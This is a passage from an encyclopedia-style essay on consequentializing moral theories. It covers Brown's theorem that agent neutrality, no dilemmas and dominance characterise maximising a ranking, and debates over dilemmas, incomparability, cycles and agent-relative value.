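| Act 4 | −1 | 20 | 19 | 10 | required | required | permitted |

Act 4 is best in total and best for others, so Sider's rule, like utilitarianism, requires Edouard to give everything away. The Schefflerian rule lets him choose act 1 instead. It also allows for *supererogatory* acts, which go beyond the call of duty, and Portmore counts acts 3 and 4 among them. Act 2 is wrong because act 1 is better both for others and on the adjusted total.

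These double rankings are unlike ordinary rankings. On the Schefflerian rule, act 1 outranks act 2, but act 4 neither outranks nor is outranked by either of them. So "neither outranks the other" cannot mean "equally good", and no assignment of one number to each act could reproduce these relations. Sider wrote that his rankings matter only in determining which acts are right, and that they do not measure which outcomes are better.

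Splawn (2001), in *The Self-other Asymmetry and Act-utilitarianism*, argued that Sider's rule fails and that no recognisably act-utilitarian theory could include the difference between self and others. Ashford (2001), in *A Response to Splawn*, replied that Sider does get the kind of maximisation he wanted, in which agents must maximise everyone's welfare except their own. But she agreed that his rule misses some common intuitions about the difference between self and others.

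Portmore shows how to include constraints and permissions in a single theory by adding another multiplier, which counts any harm that an agent causes by violating a constraint 500 times. Suppose the agent can prevent other people from committing 499 murders only by committing one himself, and nothing else is at stake. If we count each victim's loss as 1, murder scores −500 and refusing scores −499, so murder is wrong. If he could prevent 501 murders, committing one would be required.

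### Copying the verdicts or testing them

One reason for choosing 500 and ten is that these numbers give roughly the verdicts we wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the general form of this approach the *Footian procedure*, after Philippa Foot. It starts from the rival theory's verdicts and ranks the outcome of every permissible act above the outcomes of the impermissible alternatives. If the rival theory also specifies how much morally better some acts are than others, the procedure copies those differences too. The counterpart theory is then certain to match the original, provided that a ranking of outcomes can have the same structure as the original's ordering of acts.

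A consequentializer who uses the *coherentist procedure* treats judgements about outcomes as independent evidence. He ranks outcomes by which ones the agent ought to prefer, and he assumes that one act is morally better than another if and only if its outcome ranks higher. He then compares his judgements about acts with his judgements about preferences and revises either until they fit together.

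This is a real test only if some of our judgements about preferences do not come from judgements about acts. The encyclopedia gives an example. My child is in one group of drowning people, and a stranger named Sergio can save either that group or a somewhat larger one. I may think that Sergio ought to save the larger group and also that I ought to prefer that he save my child. Since the two judgements favour different rescues, I can't have derived one from the other.

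Such judgements can conflict with the theory we are trying to copy. Suppose a deontologist thinks it would be morally better for me to hand my daughter over to the police, but it seems that I ought to prefer the outcome in which I don't. Someone using the Footian procedure would rank handing her over higher. Someone using the coherentist procedure has to decide which judgement to give up, and may end up with a theory that disagrees with the original.

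One objection to the Footian procedure is that its result is a gimmick. According to this objection, the consequentializer relabels a deontologist's claim about acts as a claim about outcomes, with no reason to accept the new claim except that it produces the desired verdict. The encyclopedia cites Robert Nozick (1974) for this objection, and Peter Vallentyne titled a 1988 article "Gimmicky Representations of Moral Theories".

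Defenders reply that there can be independent reasons for the ranking. Bernard Williams argued, against utilitarianism, that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, but not for what they allow others to do. If so, Abe should blame himself more for breaking his own promise than for letting Bert and Carl break theirs, and it makes sense for him to prefer the outcome in which he keeps it. Portmore, in *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, gives a Kantian reason for a similar ranking. He argues that because we owe people respect, each of us ought to prefer the outcome in which we ourselves do not treat anyone merely as a means. He calls the resulting theory "Kantsequentialism".

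This is a good reply in Abe's original case, because someone could accept Williams's point before thinking about constraints. It is less helpful when Abe can break one promise today to avoid breaking two next week. All three promises are his own, so a special responsibility for his own acts seems to favour breaking just one. A reader of Portmore's essay raised a similar case, in which an oracle tells you that you will murder five people later unless you murder one now. The reader noted that the theory could forbid the murder by making the ranking depend on time as well as on the agent, but doubted whether the result would be plausible. Without an independent reason for such a ranking, the theory is again open to the charge of gimmickry.

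### Three purposes

Whether a gimmick is a problem depends on the purpose of rewriting the theory. The most common purpose is to improve on utilitarianism. Many people who reject utilitarianism are still drawn to the thought that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. A counterpart theory seems to combine this thought with the verdicts of common morality. It need not match any rival exactly, so its defenders can use the coherentist procedure and reject verdicts they find hard to support. But a gimmick is a problem for them, because they are proposing a theory for people to believe.

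Schroeder points out that this case for rewriting assumes that nothing equally compelling is lost. Frances Kamm, for example, grounds constraints in the *inviolability* of persons, the status of being someone whom others may not violate. We can cause or prevent violations, but we cannot change whether a person has this status. A counterpart theory can count violations as bad, but doing so is not the same as valuing inviolability. Someone who finds Kamm's explanation more compelling than the thought about best outcomes has no reason to exchange it for that thought, and Schroeder doubts that argument could settle which is more compelling.

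Sachs (2008) raises a different objection in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?*. Once a consequentialist has found a ranking that fits a deontologist's verdicts, the deontologist can usually adopt the ranking too. She can then agree that it is always permissible to bring about the highest-ranked outcome, while denying that this is what makes acts right. Both theories now have the attractive verdicts and the attractive principle. To keep an advantage, the consequentialist has to say that the compelling part of his theory is its explanation of rightness, which the deontologist rejects.

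Other philosophers rewrite theories to use them in decision theory, the formal study of choice when we are unsure what will happen. A rule against breaking promises does not by itself tell Dana how to treat a 10 per cent chance of breaking one. If a broken promise carries a penalty of 5 units, that chance carries a penalty of half a unit, which she can weigh against other things. Seth Lazar describes his interest in the method as "purely instrumental". Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele, who also build such models, admit that the models misrepresent or obscure a deontologist's reasons. The charge of gimmickry is harmless to this use of the method, since nobody has to believe the counterpart theory. But the model does have to give the right verdicts, and those depend on the size of the penalty. Any penalty above 2 implies that Dana should drive Luis when she is certain of the outcomes,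 but penalties of 3 and 300 lead to very different advice about risks.

In later work, Dreier aimed to show that the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is unimportant. He compares a theory and its consequentialist counterpart to temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, two notations for the same facts. If he is right, calling the counterpart a gimmick is no objection to it, because each theory is equally a restatement of the other. His argument assumes that theories with the same verdicts do not differ in any important way, which many philosophers deny. Schroeder observes that the argument also conflicts with the project of improving on utilitarianism by rewriting its rivals, because if a deontological theory and its counterpart are the same theory, the counterpart cannot be more attractive.

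Dreier's argument also requires every plausible rival to have a consequentialist counterpart with exactly the same verdicts. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argued that every plausible rival can be consequentialized. The restriction to plausible rivals matters because some theories have verdicts that no ranking of the usual kind can reproduce. Anyone who defends Portmore's claim must either find an unusual ranking for those theories or argue that they are implausible.

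## When can a single ranking of outcomes produce a theory's verdicts?

If a theory permits at least one option on a menu, some ranking of outcomes fits its verdict on that menu. The theory's verdicts on different menus may not all fit the same ranking. We could use a new ranking for each menu, but the rankings would then only restate the theory's verdicts. Brown identified exactly which theories have verdicts that all fit a single ranking.

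### Exactly one thing to maximise

Brown's model contains agents and possible worlds. A choice situation consists of an agent *i* and a menu *A*, which is a finite, nonempty set of worlds. Each world on the menu is the outcome, in the broad sense, of one of the agent's options. A *rightness function* R represents a theory's verdicts by picking out from each menu the set Rᵢ(A) of worlds that agent *i* may choose. Choosing any other world in *A* is wrong. For example, let *x* be the world in which Dana drives Luis to the hospital, *y* the world in which she works and pays for his taxi, and *z* the world in which she works and leaves him stranded. If a theory forbids only *z*, then Rᵢ({x, y, z}) = {x, y} when *i* is Dana.

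A theory of the good is a ranking of all possible worlds. If we write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y", Brown's rankings have two main properties:

- They are *complete*. For any worlds x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x. If both hold, x and y are equally good.
- They are *transitive*. If x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

A world is a *greatest element* of a menu if it is at least as good as every world on the menu. A rightness function *maximises* a ranking if, for every agent and every menu, the permissible worlds are exactly the greatest elements. Brown defines consequentialism as the claim that R maximises exactly one complete ranking of worlds.

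A rightness function can maximise at most one complete ranking. If two complete rankings differ, they differ about some pair of worlds, and so they have different greatest elements when that pair is the whole menu. The remaining question is whether a theory's rightness function maximises any ranking.

The words "exactly one" matter because a consequentializer wants to show that a deontologist's own theory is a form of consequentialism, and producing a counterpart does not obviously do that. As Brown points out, if I hire you to paint my red house blue and you build a blue replica next to it, my house is still red. His solution is to let the consequentializer define "the good" as the thing that ought to be maximised, meaning the thing whose maximisation is both necessary and sufficient for acting rightly. Necessity alone would be too weak, since every act maximises the number of integers.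 If some ranking reproduces the deontologist's verdicts, her own theory then implies that the good, so defined, exists.

But with this definition, consequentialism becomes the claim that the thing that ought to be maximised ought to be maximised, which sounds like a tautology. Brown compares it to phlogiston theory. Eighteenth-century chemists introduced "phlogiston" as the name of a substance that all combustible bodies release when they burn. "Combustion releases the thing that combustion releases" also sounds like a tautology, but it is false, because there is no such substance. A sentence of the form "the F is F" is true only if exactly one thing is F, so consequentialism differs from the trivial claim that anything that ought to be maximised ought to be maximised.

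A moral theory can therefore conflict with consequentialism by implying that nothing ought to be maximised, or that more than one thing ought to be. This also lets deontologists avoid saying that we are sometimes required to do less good than we could, which Dreier thought sounded paradoxical. Brown suggests they say instead that there is no such thing as the good, meaning a single thing that everyone ought to maximise.

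### Three conditions

Brown proves that a rightness function is consequentialist if and only if it satisfies three conditions for all agents *i* and *j* and all menus *A* and *B*.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A) | Agents with the same menu may choose the same worlds. |
| No moral dilemmas | Rᵢ(A) ≠ ∅ | Every menu has at least one permissible option. |
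| Dominance | If x and y are both in A and in B, and x ∈ Rᵢ(A) but y ∉ Rᵢ(A), then y ∉ Rᵢ(B) | If x is right and y wrong on one menu, y is wrong on every menu that includes x. |

Dominance is the least familiar of these. Suppose that when Dana has all three options, driving Luis is right and paying for a taxi is wrong. Dominance implies that as long as she can still drive him, paying for a taxi remains wrong, even if she can no longer leave him stranded or gains a fourth option. If her car breaks down and she can't drive him, paying for a taxi may become right.

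A theory can violate any one of these conditions while satisfying the other two. The constraint that forbids Abe to break his promise violates agent neutrality, and Brown argues that even if each agent has a separate ranking, there is still no single thing for everyone to maximise. A theory that permits any option whose outcome is good enough compared with the best available can violate dominance, because adding or removing the best option changes what counts as good enough. A theory with absolute prohibitions can violate the condition on dilemmas.

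Brown assumes that every pairing of an agent with a finite menu counts as a choice situation, even if the menu includes worlds in which that agent never existed. He admits this is unrealistic. If we counted only the worlds an agent could bring about, perhaps no two agents would ever share a menu, and agent neutrality would exclude nothing. Dominance has a similar weakness, since it applies only when two menus have at least two worlds in common.

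### The proof

If R maximises a complete, transitive ranking, it satisfies agent neutrality, no dilemmas and dominance. Agent neutrality holds because the ranking is the same for everyone. There are no dilemmas because every finite menu has at least one greatest element. Dominance holds because if x is right and y is wrong on some menu, then x ranks strictly above y, so y cannot be a greatest element of any menu that includes x.

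To prove the other direction, we start with a rightness function that satisfies the three conditions and construct a ranking from it.

1. **Define the ranking.** Pick any agent, and let x ≽ y if and only if x is permissible for that agent when x and y are the only options.

2. **It is complete.** Since there are no dilemmas, at least one of x and y is permissible when they are the only options. So x ≽ y or y ≽ x.

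3. **It is transitive.** Suppose it were not, so that x ≽ y and y ≽ z, but not x ≽ z. Then x is wrong on the menu {x, z}, and z must be right there. By dominance, x is also wrong on {x, y, z}. If y were right on that larger menu, dominance would make x wrong on {x, y}, which contradicts x ≽ y. So y is wrong too. If z were right, dominance would make y wrong on {y, z}, which contradicts y ≽ z. So all three options are wrong, and we have a dilemma after all.

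4. **It gives the right verdicts on larger menus.** Suppose x is right on a menu A. If some y in A were strictly better than x, then y would be right and x wrong on {x, y}, and dominance would make x wrong on A. So x is a greatest element of A. Now suppose x is in A but wrong. Something else in A, say y, must be right, and by dominance x is wrong on {x, y}. So x is not at least as good as y, and is not a greatest element.

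5. **It works for everyone.** By agent neutrality, the ranking we constructed for one agent gives the correct verdicts for all of them.

The third step explains what is wrong with Dana's choices on her three Saturdays, when she picked *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. Suppose her theory required each of those choices. If all three options were available at once, dominance would make *y* wrong because of *x*, *z* wrong because of *y*, and *x* wrong because of *z*. Her theory would therefore violate either dominance or the condition on dilemmas.

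### Dominance in economics

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, point out that a rightness function is formally the same as a choice function in decision theory, except that it records permissible choices instead of actual ones and may select nothing. Many results about choice therefore apply to morality with little change. Dominance is the *weak axiom of revealed preference* applied to permissibility. Economists use that axiom to test whether somebody's choices could come from one stable set of preferences. If a shopper takes x and rejects y on one occasion, she should not take y on another when x is also available.

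Amartya Sen divided the requirement into two parts. His *contraction* condition, property α, requires that an option that is right on a menu stay right if other options are removed. His *expansion* condition, property β, requires that if two options are both right on a menu, adding more options either leaves both right or makes both wrong. If there are no dilemmas, the two conditions together are equivalent to dominance.

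Contraction and expansion together imply dominance. Suppose dominance fails, so that x is right and y is wrong on A, but y is right on B, which also includes x. By contraction, both x and y are right on the menu {x, y}. By expansion, they must then have the same status on A, but x is right there and y is wrong. Conversely, dominance implies expansion by itself, but it implies contraction only if there are no dilemmas. Without that assumption, a theory could permit x on a large menu and forbid everything on a smaller one that includes x. Dominance would not rule this out, because the smaller menu has no right option to dominate x.

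Dietrich and List also state a more general test, adapted from Marcel Richter's work in 1971, for whether *any* relation between options can represent a theory, even one that is neither complete nor transitive. Suppose that for each option on a menu containing x, there is some situation in which x is right while that option is available. Then x must be right on that menu too. If a theory fails this test, no ranking can represent it as "choose what ranks at least as high as everything else" unless we redescribe the options.

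### How much does consequentialism exclude?

With one agent and three worlds, there are seven menus: three with a single world, three with two, and one with all three. A theory can permit any subset of each menu, including none of it. That gives 2 possibilities for each one-world menu, 4 for each two-world menu and 8 for the largest, so the number of rightness functions is

2³ × 4³ × 8 = 4,096.

If every menu must have a permissible option, the possibilities fall to 1, 3 and 7, and the number of rightness functions is

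1³ × 3³ × 7 = 189.

There are 13 complete rankings of three worlds. Six have no ties, six tie two worlds, and one ties all three. Each ranking gives a different rightness function. The condition on dilemmas reduces the 4,096 possible functions to 189, and dominance reduces those to the 13 that the rankings give.

The proportion shrinks quickly as the model grows. With four worlds, there are more than four billion rightness functions, of which about 26 million have no dilemmas, but only 75 complete rankings. Adding a second agent to the three-world case raises the number of rightness functions from 4,096 to about 16.8 million, but the number of consequentialist functions stays at 13 because they must be agent-neutral.

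So consequentialism, as Brown defines it, is not vacuous. But we can't conclude from these numbers that it excludes anything interesting, since most of the excluded functions are jumbles of verdicts that nobody would defend. The importance of Brown's result depends on whether consequentialism also excludes theories that people take seriously.

### When everything is wrong

In *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, Suikkanen gives the example of David, who has promised to call both his wife and a friend at exactly 5 p.m. because he is forgetful. He can call his wife, call his friend or call neither. Suppose David accepts a theory on which it is always wrong to break a promise. Every option breaks at least one promise, so every option is wrong, and R selects none of them.

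Giving broken promises lexical priority, the usual way to represent an absolute prohibition, does not reproduce the original theory's verdicts here. Calling either person breaks one promise and calling neither breaks two, so the counterpart theory permits David to call either person, while the original theory forbids both calls. Increasing the penalty for a broken promise would not help, since it would apply equally to both calls.

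Not every hard choice is a dilemma in this sense. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, distinguishes genuine dilemmas from cases in which an agent cannot tell which option is right, and from conflicts of obligation in general. David may owe his friend an apology whatever he does, but calling his wife may still be right if his promise to her matters more. Absolute prohibitions do not always lead to dilemmas either. If a theory prohibited only killing, torture and similar acts, an agent could usually comply by keeping still. An absolute prohibition on breaking promises is more likely to lead to dilemmas, because people can make incompatible promises.

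Suikkanen also uses Peter Vallentyne's distinction between *prohibition dilemmas*, in which no option is permissible, and *obligation dilemmas*, in which two or more mutually exclusive options are each required. Brown's theorem concerns prohibition dilemmas, because R specifies only which options are permissible. W. D. Ross and others have thought obligation dilemmas conceptually impossible, on the grounds that a required act must be permissible and its alternatives forbidden. According to Suikkanen, Sayre-McCord showed that deriving a contradiction from an obligation dilemma requires further premises that are not truths of logic.

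Dreier responds to prohibition dilemmas by rejecting the theories that imply them. He claimed that every *plausible* theory has a consequentialist counterpart, and he does not think these theories are plausible. Brown also finds moral dilemmas implausible, but he thinks it is a substantive question whether they are possible. In his view, consequentialism has content because it rules them out, and he thinks it is right to do so. If Dreier defends his claim by dismissing dilemmas, he needs a moral argument against them, and consequentialists cannot claim that their theory can represent whatever anyone might reasonably believe.

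Someone who dismisses every theory with dilemmas may also have to dismiss utilitarianism. Suikkanen reports a case of Portmore's in which God offers to make total utility equal to whatever natural number an agent picks, or zero if she picks none. Whatever number she picks, a larger one would have been better, so a utilitarian must say that she acts wrongly. Brown avoids this by considering only finite menus. He notes that infinite menus would allow some dilemmas in consequentialism, but they would not account for David's case, since he has only three options.

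### Gaps in the ranking

Perhaps David's two calls are incomparable, meaning that neither outcome is better and they are not equally good. A ranking can allow this if we drop completeness from its definition and keep the rest. Neither call is then at least as good as the other, so neither is a greatest element. If calling neither person is worse, no option on David's menu is permissible, which seems to be what the absolutist wanted.

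Brown replies that if rankings can have gaps, we should stop defining maximisation in terms of greatest elements. He imagines promising to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Great Britain and taking her to Salisbury Cathedral. She could complain if she learned that some other sight was more impressive. But she has no complaint if she learns only that the cathedral is not at least as impressive as Stonehenge because the two are incomparable, since Stonehenge is not more impressive either. In general, if something is not among the best, there must be something better.

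An option is a *maximal element* of a menu if nothing on the menu is strictly better. Maximal and greatest elements are the same in a complete ranking, but if the ranking has gaps, an option can be maximal without being greatest, as both of David's calls are. Brown thinks a consequentialist must at least accept that choosing one of the best options is permissible. If so, David may make either call and faces no dilemma. Every finite menu has a maximal element, however many gaps the ranking has.

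I find it hard to see how a consequentialist could resist this.

Dreier makes a similar point about pairs of acts that a ranking leaves uncompared. He doesn't see why a gap of this kind should rule out both acts. Suikkanen answers that this objection applies to prohibition dilemmas in general, so it does not show that consequentialists in particular cannot have them.

He has a different worry, that gaps produce dilemmas in the wrong cases. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at a café, and a demon tells you that if you do, she will suffer 20 years of excruciating pain. If keeping promises and preventing harm are incomparable values, both options are wrong, though hardly anyone would regard this as a dilemma. To avoid this, consequentializers could say that the two values are incomparable only within a certain range. But if they choose the range to fit the cases that already seemed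 to be dilemmas, their theory of value does not explain why those cases are dilemmas.

Gaps in the ranking also cannot make an agent's only option wrong, because every world is at least as good as itself. Dietrich and List note that representing such a verdict would require a relation on which an option is not at least as good as itself. An absolutist might reply that an agent with one option has no choice to make, and so is not in a dilemma.

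If we accept Brown's preference for maximal elements, gaps create a problem for dominance instead. Suppose that driving Luis is incomparable both with working for $500 and with working for $510, but working for $510 is better than working for $500. When Dana can only drive or work for $500, both are permissible. When she can also work for $510, driving is still permissible but working for $500 is wrong. Her theory satisfies Sen's contraction condition but violates expansion. Many people would find these verdicts reasonable, so allowing gaps adds useful flexibility.

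If rankings can have gaps, a theory's verdicts can't distinguish ties from gaps. Replacing every tie between different worlds with a gap doesn't change which worlds are strictly better than which, so the maximal elements of every menu stay the same. A rightness function R that maximises the original ranking therefore also maximises the new one. If consequentialism still requires R to maximise *exactly one* ranking, that ranking can't contain any such ties, so no two different worlds can be equally good. Brown considers this an unattractive way to define consequentialism. A consequentialist could require only that R maximise at least one ranking, but would then have to give up the idea that a theory's verdicts determine what the good is.

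Peterson (2008) pointed out in *The Asymmetry Argument* that gaps in a ranking can produce dilemmas, and he later defended a consequentialism with an incomplete ranking. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Dimensions of Consequentialism*, he combines it with the claim that rightness and wrongness come in degrees. On this view, both of David's calls could be partly right and partly wrong. That does not reproduce the absolutist's verdict that both are simply wrong, though it may be a sensible description of David's situation.

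### Rankings that go round in a circle

Peterson's 2008 paper mentions another possible source of dilemmas. If A's outcome is better than B's, B's is better than C's, and C's is better than A's, then every option has a better alternative. A consequentialist who forbids any option with a better alternative must forbid all three.

A cyclic ranking violates transitivity, which most philosophers consider part of the meaning of "better than". Some doubt transitivity for reasons unrelated to dilemmas. *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* considers giving it up to escape impossibility theorems about the value of different populations, in the hope that enough structure will remain for some form of consequentialism to guide choices. In *Deontic Cycling and the Structure of Commonsense Morality* (2012), Tim Willenken argues that almost anything recognisable as common morality generates cycles,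 in which an agent has stronger reason to do B than A, C than B, and A than C. *Action Individuation and Deontic Cycling* (2012) replies that these cycles depend on an idiosyncratic way of dividing up actions and disappear when actions are divided in the traditional ways.

Even if cycles are possible, they do not fit David's problem. To put his three options in a cycle, we would have to rank calling neither person above calling one of them, even though calling neither breaks both promises. And if calling neither were impossible, the absolutist would still say that both calls are wrong. A cycle could not give that verdict with only two options, because one call cannot be both better and worse than the other.

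Whether a cycle leads to a dilemma also depends on the rule for choosing. Dietrich and List describe a rule that counts how many options on the menu each option ranks at least as high as, and permits those with the highest count. In a cycle of three, each option beats one alternative and ties with itself, so all three are permissible, whereas Peterson concludes from the same ranking that none is.

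We can count how much freedom these changes provide in the case of one agent and three worlds.

| Ranking | Permissible options | Possible rightness functions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and transitive | Greatest | 13 |
| Transitive, gaps allowed | Maximal | 19 |
| Complete, intransitivity allowed | Greatest | 27 |
| Transitive, gaps allowed | Greatest | 29 |
| Any relation at all | Greatest | 125 |

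Even the last row covers only about 3 per cent of the 4,096 rightness functions. It also includes relations on which some worlds are not as good as themselves, which is a lot to accept to get a representation.

### Thresholds, double rankings and impossible options

Suikkanen considers four other ways to include dilemmas and finds that each either produces dilemmas where there seem to be none, or needs assumptions whose only support is that they produce dilemmas in the right cases.

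One method is to make an option permissible only if its outcome is good enough in absolute terms. If every available outcome falls below the threshold, every option is wrong. But suppose you are holding down a button. If you let go, Timothy's arm will break, and if you don't, five billion people will die. Both outcomes may be below the threshold, yet letting go is surely right. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, since there can always be one option just below it and another far below. We could instead make an option permissible only if its outcome is, say, 15 per cent better than the next best. It would then be wrong to buy any chocolate bar in a shop where several are about equally good.

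Another method uses two rankings and permits only options that come top in both. If one ranks outcomes by how good they are for David's wife and the other by how good they are for his friend, each of his calls could come top in only one ranking, so neither would be permitted. But buying one brand of soap is better for its makers and buying another is better for theirs, so this method makes choosing a soap a dilemma too. Suikkanen observes that the method is also a version of the appeal to gaps, because if we combine the rankings by counting one outcome as at least as good as another only when both agree, the result is an incomplete ranking.

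Portmore has suggested that the ranking might depend on what the agent actually does. Suppose we count only the preferences of people who actually exist, and a couple want a child, but the child would strongly prefer never to have existed. If they have the child, its preference outweighs theirs, and not having it would have been better. If they don't, there is no child whose preference counts, and having it would have been better. So whatever they do, they should have done the other thing. A theory of value that somebody might hold for other reasons can therefore produce real dilemmas. But this explanation does not apply to David, because the same people exist with the same preferences whichever call he makes. A consequentializer could stipulate that each call is worse relative to its being made, but would then have to explain what that means and why David should care.

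Talbot (2020), in *Why Impossible Options Are Better*, argues that all these approaches are inadequate and that we should include impossible acts in the comparison. David cannot call both people at 5 p.m., but the outcome in which he does would be better than any he can bring about. If we compare his real options with that one, all of them are wrong. This method keeps the ranking complete and transitive, and changes only which options are ranked.

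Suikkanen objects that there is nearly always some impossible act that would be better than anything we can do, so we would face dilemmas constantly. We might avoid this by including impossible acts only when the agent is to blame for making them impossible. That works for David, who made both promises, but not for Sophie, whose captor makes her choose which of her children will die, because she did nothing to make it impossible to save both.

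An advantage of impossible options is that their effects are limited. Adding one can make every real option wrong, but it can never make a worse option right in place of a better one. The ranking still orders the real options, so it can show that David does less wrong by calling one person than by calling neither. Talbot thinks theories of this kind should account for degrees of wrongness and for what people ought to do given that they will act wrongly anyway. A cycle could not capture these degrees of wrongness in David's case, because it would have to rank calling neither person above one of the calls.

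## Can the best outcome differ from one agent to another?

Suppose Abe must keep his promise even if Bert and Carl will then break theirs, and Bert and Carl are each under the same constraint. No single set of fixed penalties for their broken promises gives all three verdicts, so consequentialists who want to include the constraint usually give each person a separate ranking of outcomes.

Amartya Sen defended this approach in two articles from 1982 and 1983. He proposed that the value of a state of affairs can depend on the position of the person evaluating it. He asked why Desdemona's death must have the same moral value from the position of Othello, her husband, lover and killer, as from that of somebody uninvolved. Similarly, the outcome in which Abe breaks his promise could be worse from Abe's position and better from a passer-by's. Abe and the passer-by would not contradict each other,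 just as two people in different places can truthfully give different distances to the same town.

According to *Consequentializing Constraints*, theories of this kind give each agent the goal of minimising his own violations, which takes priority over the shared goal of minimising everybody's. Unlike an outright prohibition, such a goal could in principle give way to the agent's other legitimate goals.

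### Ranking worlds together with people

Two runners in a race have the same goal of winning, although a win for one is a loss for the other. Brown uses this comparison to explain how, under an agent-relative theory, everybody might still be required to maximise the same thing. Perhaps we all ought to maximise goodness relative to the agent, and each of us does so in our own way.

To make this precise, he borrows the idea of a *centred world*, a pair of a world and a person, from the philosophy of language. If you and I both say "I have a beard", we seem to be saying the same thing. What we say could be the set of centred worlds in which the person has a beard in the world they are paired with. It can't be a set of possible worlds, because the worlds in which I have a beard are not the ones in which you do.

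A theory of the good can then rank centred worlds. If (x, Abe) ≽ (y, Abe), then x is at least as good as y relative to Abe. In a theory that values only respect for rights, (x, i) ≽ (y, j) if and only if person i violates no more rights in x than person j violates in y. A rightness function R maximises a ranking of this kind if, for every agent i and menu A,

Rᵢ(A) = {x in A : (x, i) ≽ (y, i) for every y in A}.

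Two agents with the same menu can now have different permissible options, as the constraint requires. But this formula compares only pairs with the same agent i. The ranking also compares pairs with different agents, such as (x, Abe) and (y, Bert), and no verdict depends on those comparisons. Brown's objection follows in a few steps.

1. Suppose that R maximises some ranking of centred worlds, and that Abe and Bert are the only agents.
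2. Construct a second ranking that keeps Abe's pairs in their original order and Bert's pairs in theirs, but puts all of Abe's above all of Bert's.
3. Construct a third in the same way, with all of Bert's pairs above all of Abe's.
4. R maximises both new rankings, since they differ from the original only in comparisons between people.
5. The two new rankings differ from each other, so R maximises more than one ranking.

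So no rightness function maximises *exactly one* ranking of centred worlds. If consequentialism requires a rightness function to do so, it is self-contradictory, or as Brown puts it, "trivially false".

The penalties used earlier to represent Abe's constraint illustrate this. Let x be the world in which only Abe breaks his promise, and y the world in which only Bert and Carl break theirs. Abe's numbers were −3 for x and −2 for y, and Bert's were −1 and −4. We can add 10 to both of Bert's numbers, or subtract 10 from both, without changing what anybody ought to do.

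| Numbers used | Centred worlds from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Original | (x, Bert), (y, Abe), (x, Abe), (y, Bert) |
| Bert's plus 10 | (x, Bert), (y, Bert), (y, Abe), (x, Abe) |
| Bert's minus 10 | (y, Abe), (x, Abe), (x, Bert), (y, Bert) |

Even with only two people and two worlds, 13 different complete rankings each imply that Abe must choose y over x and Bert must choose x over y.

An obvious repair is to require exactly one ranking of worlds *for each agent* and leave out comparisons between agents. This works because verdicts on pairs of worlds determine Abe's ranking just as they determined the neutral one. The proof of Brown's theorem uses agent neutrality only to extend one agent's ranking to everyone else, so the other two conditions, no dilemmas and dominance, are enough to give each agent a ranking. The repaired definition also excludes many rightness functions. With two agents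 and three worlds, it allows 13 × 13 = 169 of about 16.8 million, compared with 13 under the agent-neutral definition.

The repair assumes that any two worlds could be Abe's only options. But he could never choose between two worlds in which he never existed, so if we count only choices he could face, his verdicts don't determine how those worlds rank, which seems a small loss.

Brown would still say that there is no single thing for everybody to maximise, though he doesn't think agent-relative theories are incoherent. A defender of these theories can answer that there is exactly one assignment of rankings to agents. Both are right about the mathematics, but the dispute remains over whether these rankings have anything to do with goodness.

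### Better relative to Abe

In *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'*, Mark Schroeder (2007) agrees that a separate ranking for each agent has the right structure for constraints. (He is not the Schroeder who wrote *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*.) But an ordinary consequentialist ranks outcomes by which is better, and we knew what "better" meant before we heard of consequentialism. It is much less clear what "better relative to Abe" means.

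Perhaps "better relative to Abe" means "better from Abe's point of view"; it doesn't mean "better for Abe". The most natural reading is that this describes how Abe sees the outcomes. But constraints would then depend on a mistake, because Abe would see his one broken promise as worse than Bert's and Carl's two, Bert would see his own as worse than Abe's and Carl's, and they could not both be right. *Good, Good For, and Good Relative To* defends the point-of-view reading, but grants that the nature of relative goodness remains open until somebody explains what it is for something to be good from a point of view.

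A third proposal is that "good" works like "I", so each speaker uses it to mean "good relative to me". Schroeder (2006) had already argued against this in *Not So Promising After All*, a reply to Portmore. Suppose a passer-by says that everyone may always bring about the best outcome. On this proposal, she means that everyone may always bring about the outcome that is best relative to *her*. But that is the outcome in which Abe breaks his promise, and the theory forbids him to break it. So the attractive principle that the theory was designed to preserve is false when she states it.

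Finally, "good relative to" might be a purely theoretical term, like "electron". We understand what electrons are through the theory that mentions them, and we believe in them because the theory explains so much. But then the choice of word doesn't matter. Schroeder invents "Agent-Relative Orangeology", on which each agent ought to bring about the most of what is orange relative to her. If "good relative to" and "orange relative to" both name whatever relation gives the right verdicts, the two theories are the same. Few people would find Orangeology compelling, or think it removes the apparent paradox in constraints.

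This objection also applies to Brown's stipulation that "the good" is whatever ought to be maximised. The stipulation makes the question of whether a theory is consequentialist precise, but it can't make the theory more attractive. We also lose an independent check. We can judge that pain is bad before we know what follows about how to act. If we have no prior grasp of "bad relative to Abe", we can only infer what is bad relative to Abe from what he ought to do.

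Defenders sometimes reply that the distinction between relative and neutral value is already well established in ethics. Schroeder thinks this gets the history wrong. In 1970 Thomas Nagel distinguished reasons that apply to everybody from reasons that apply only to some people. Derek Parfit later supplied the names "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral" (Hammerton 2017, *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*). But a reason not to murder could apply to everybody and still support a constraint. Nagel's distinction bears on constraints only because he assumed that every reason is a reason to promote some state of affairs. He then moved from talking about relative reasons to relative values, which takes for granted the connection that Schroeder wants defenders to explain.

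Hammerton argues that common morality is committed to agent-relative values, whether or not it has a word for them. We generally connect a rule with a value when the rule requires us to maximise or minimise something. Some rules of common morality seem to require each of us to minimise something of our own. For instance, if I must break at least one of several similar promises to you, I should break as few as I can. Hammerton concludes that we need agent-relative values to match such rules. The argument depends on treating these rules like the agent-neutral ones that we already associate with goodness. A sceptic could accept the rules but doubt that they correspond to any value.

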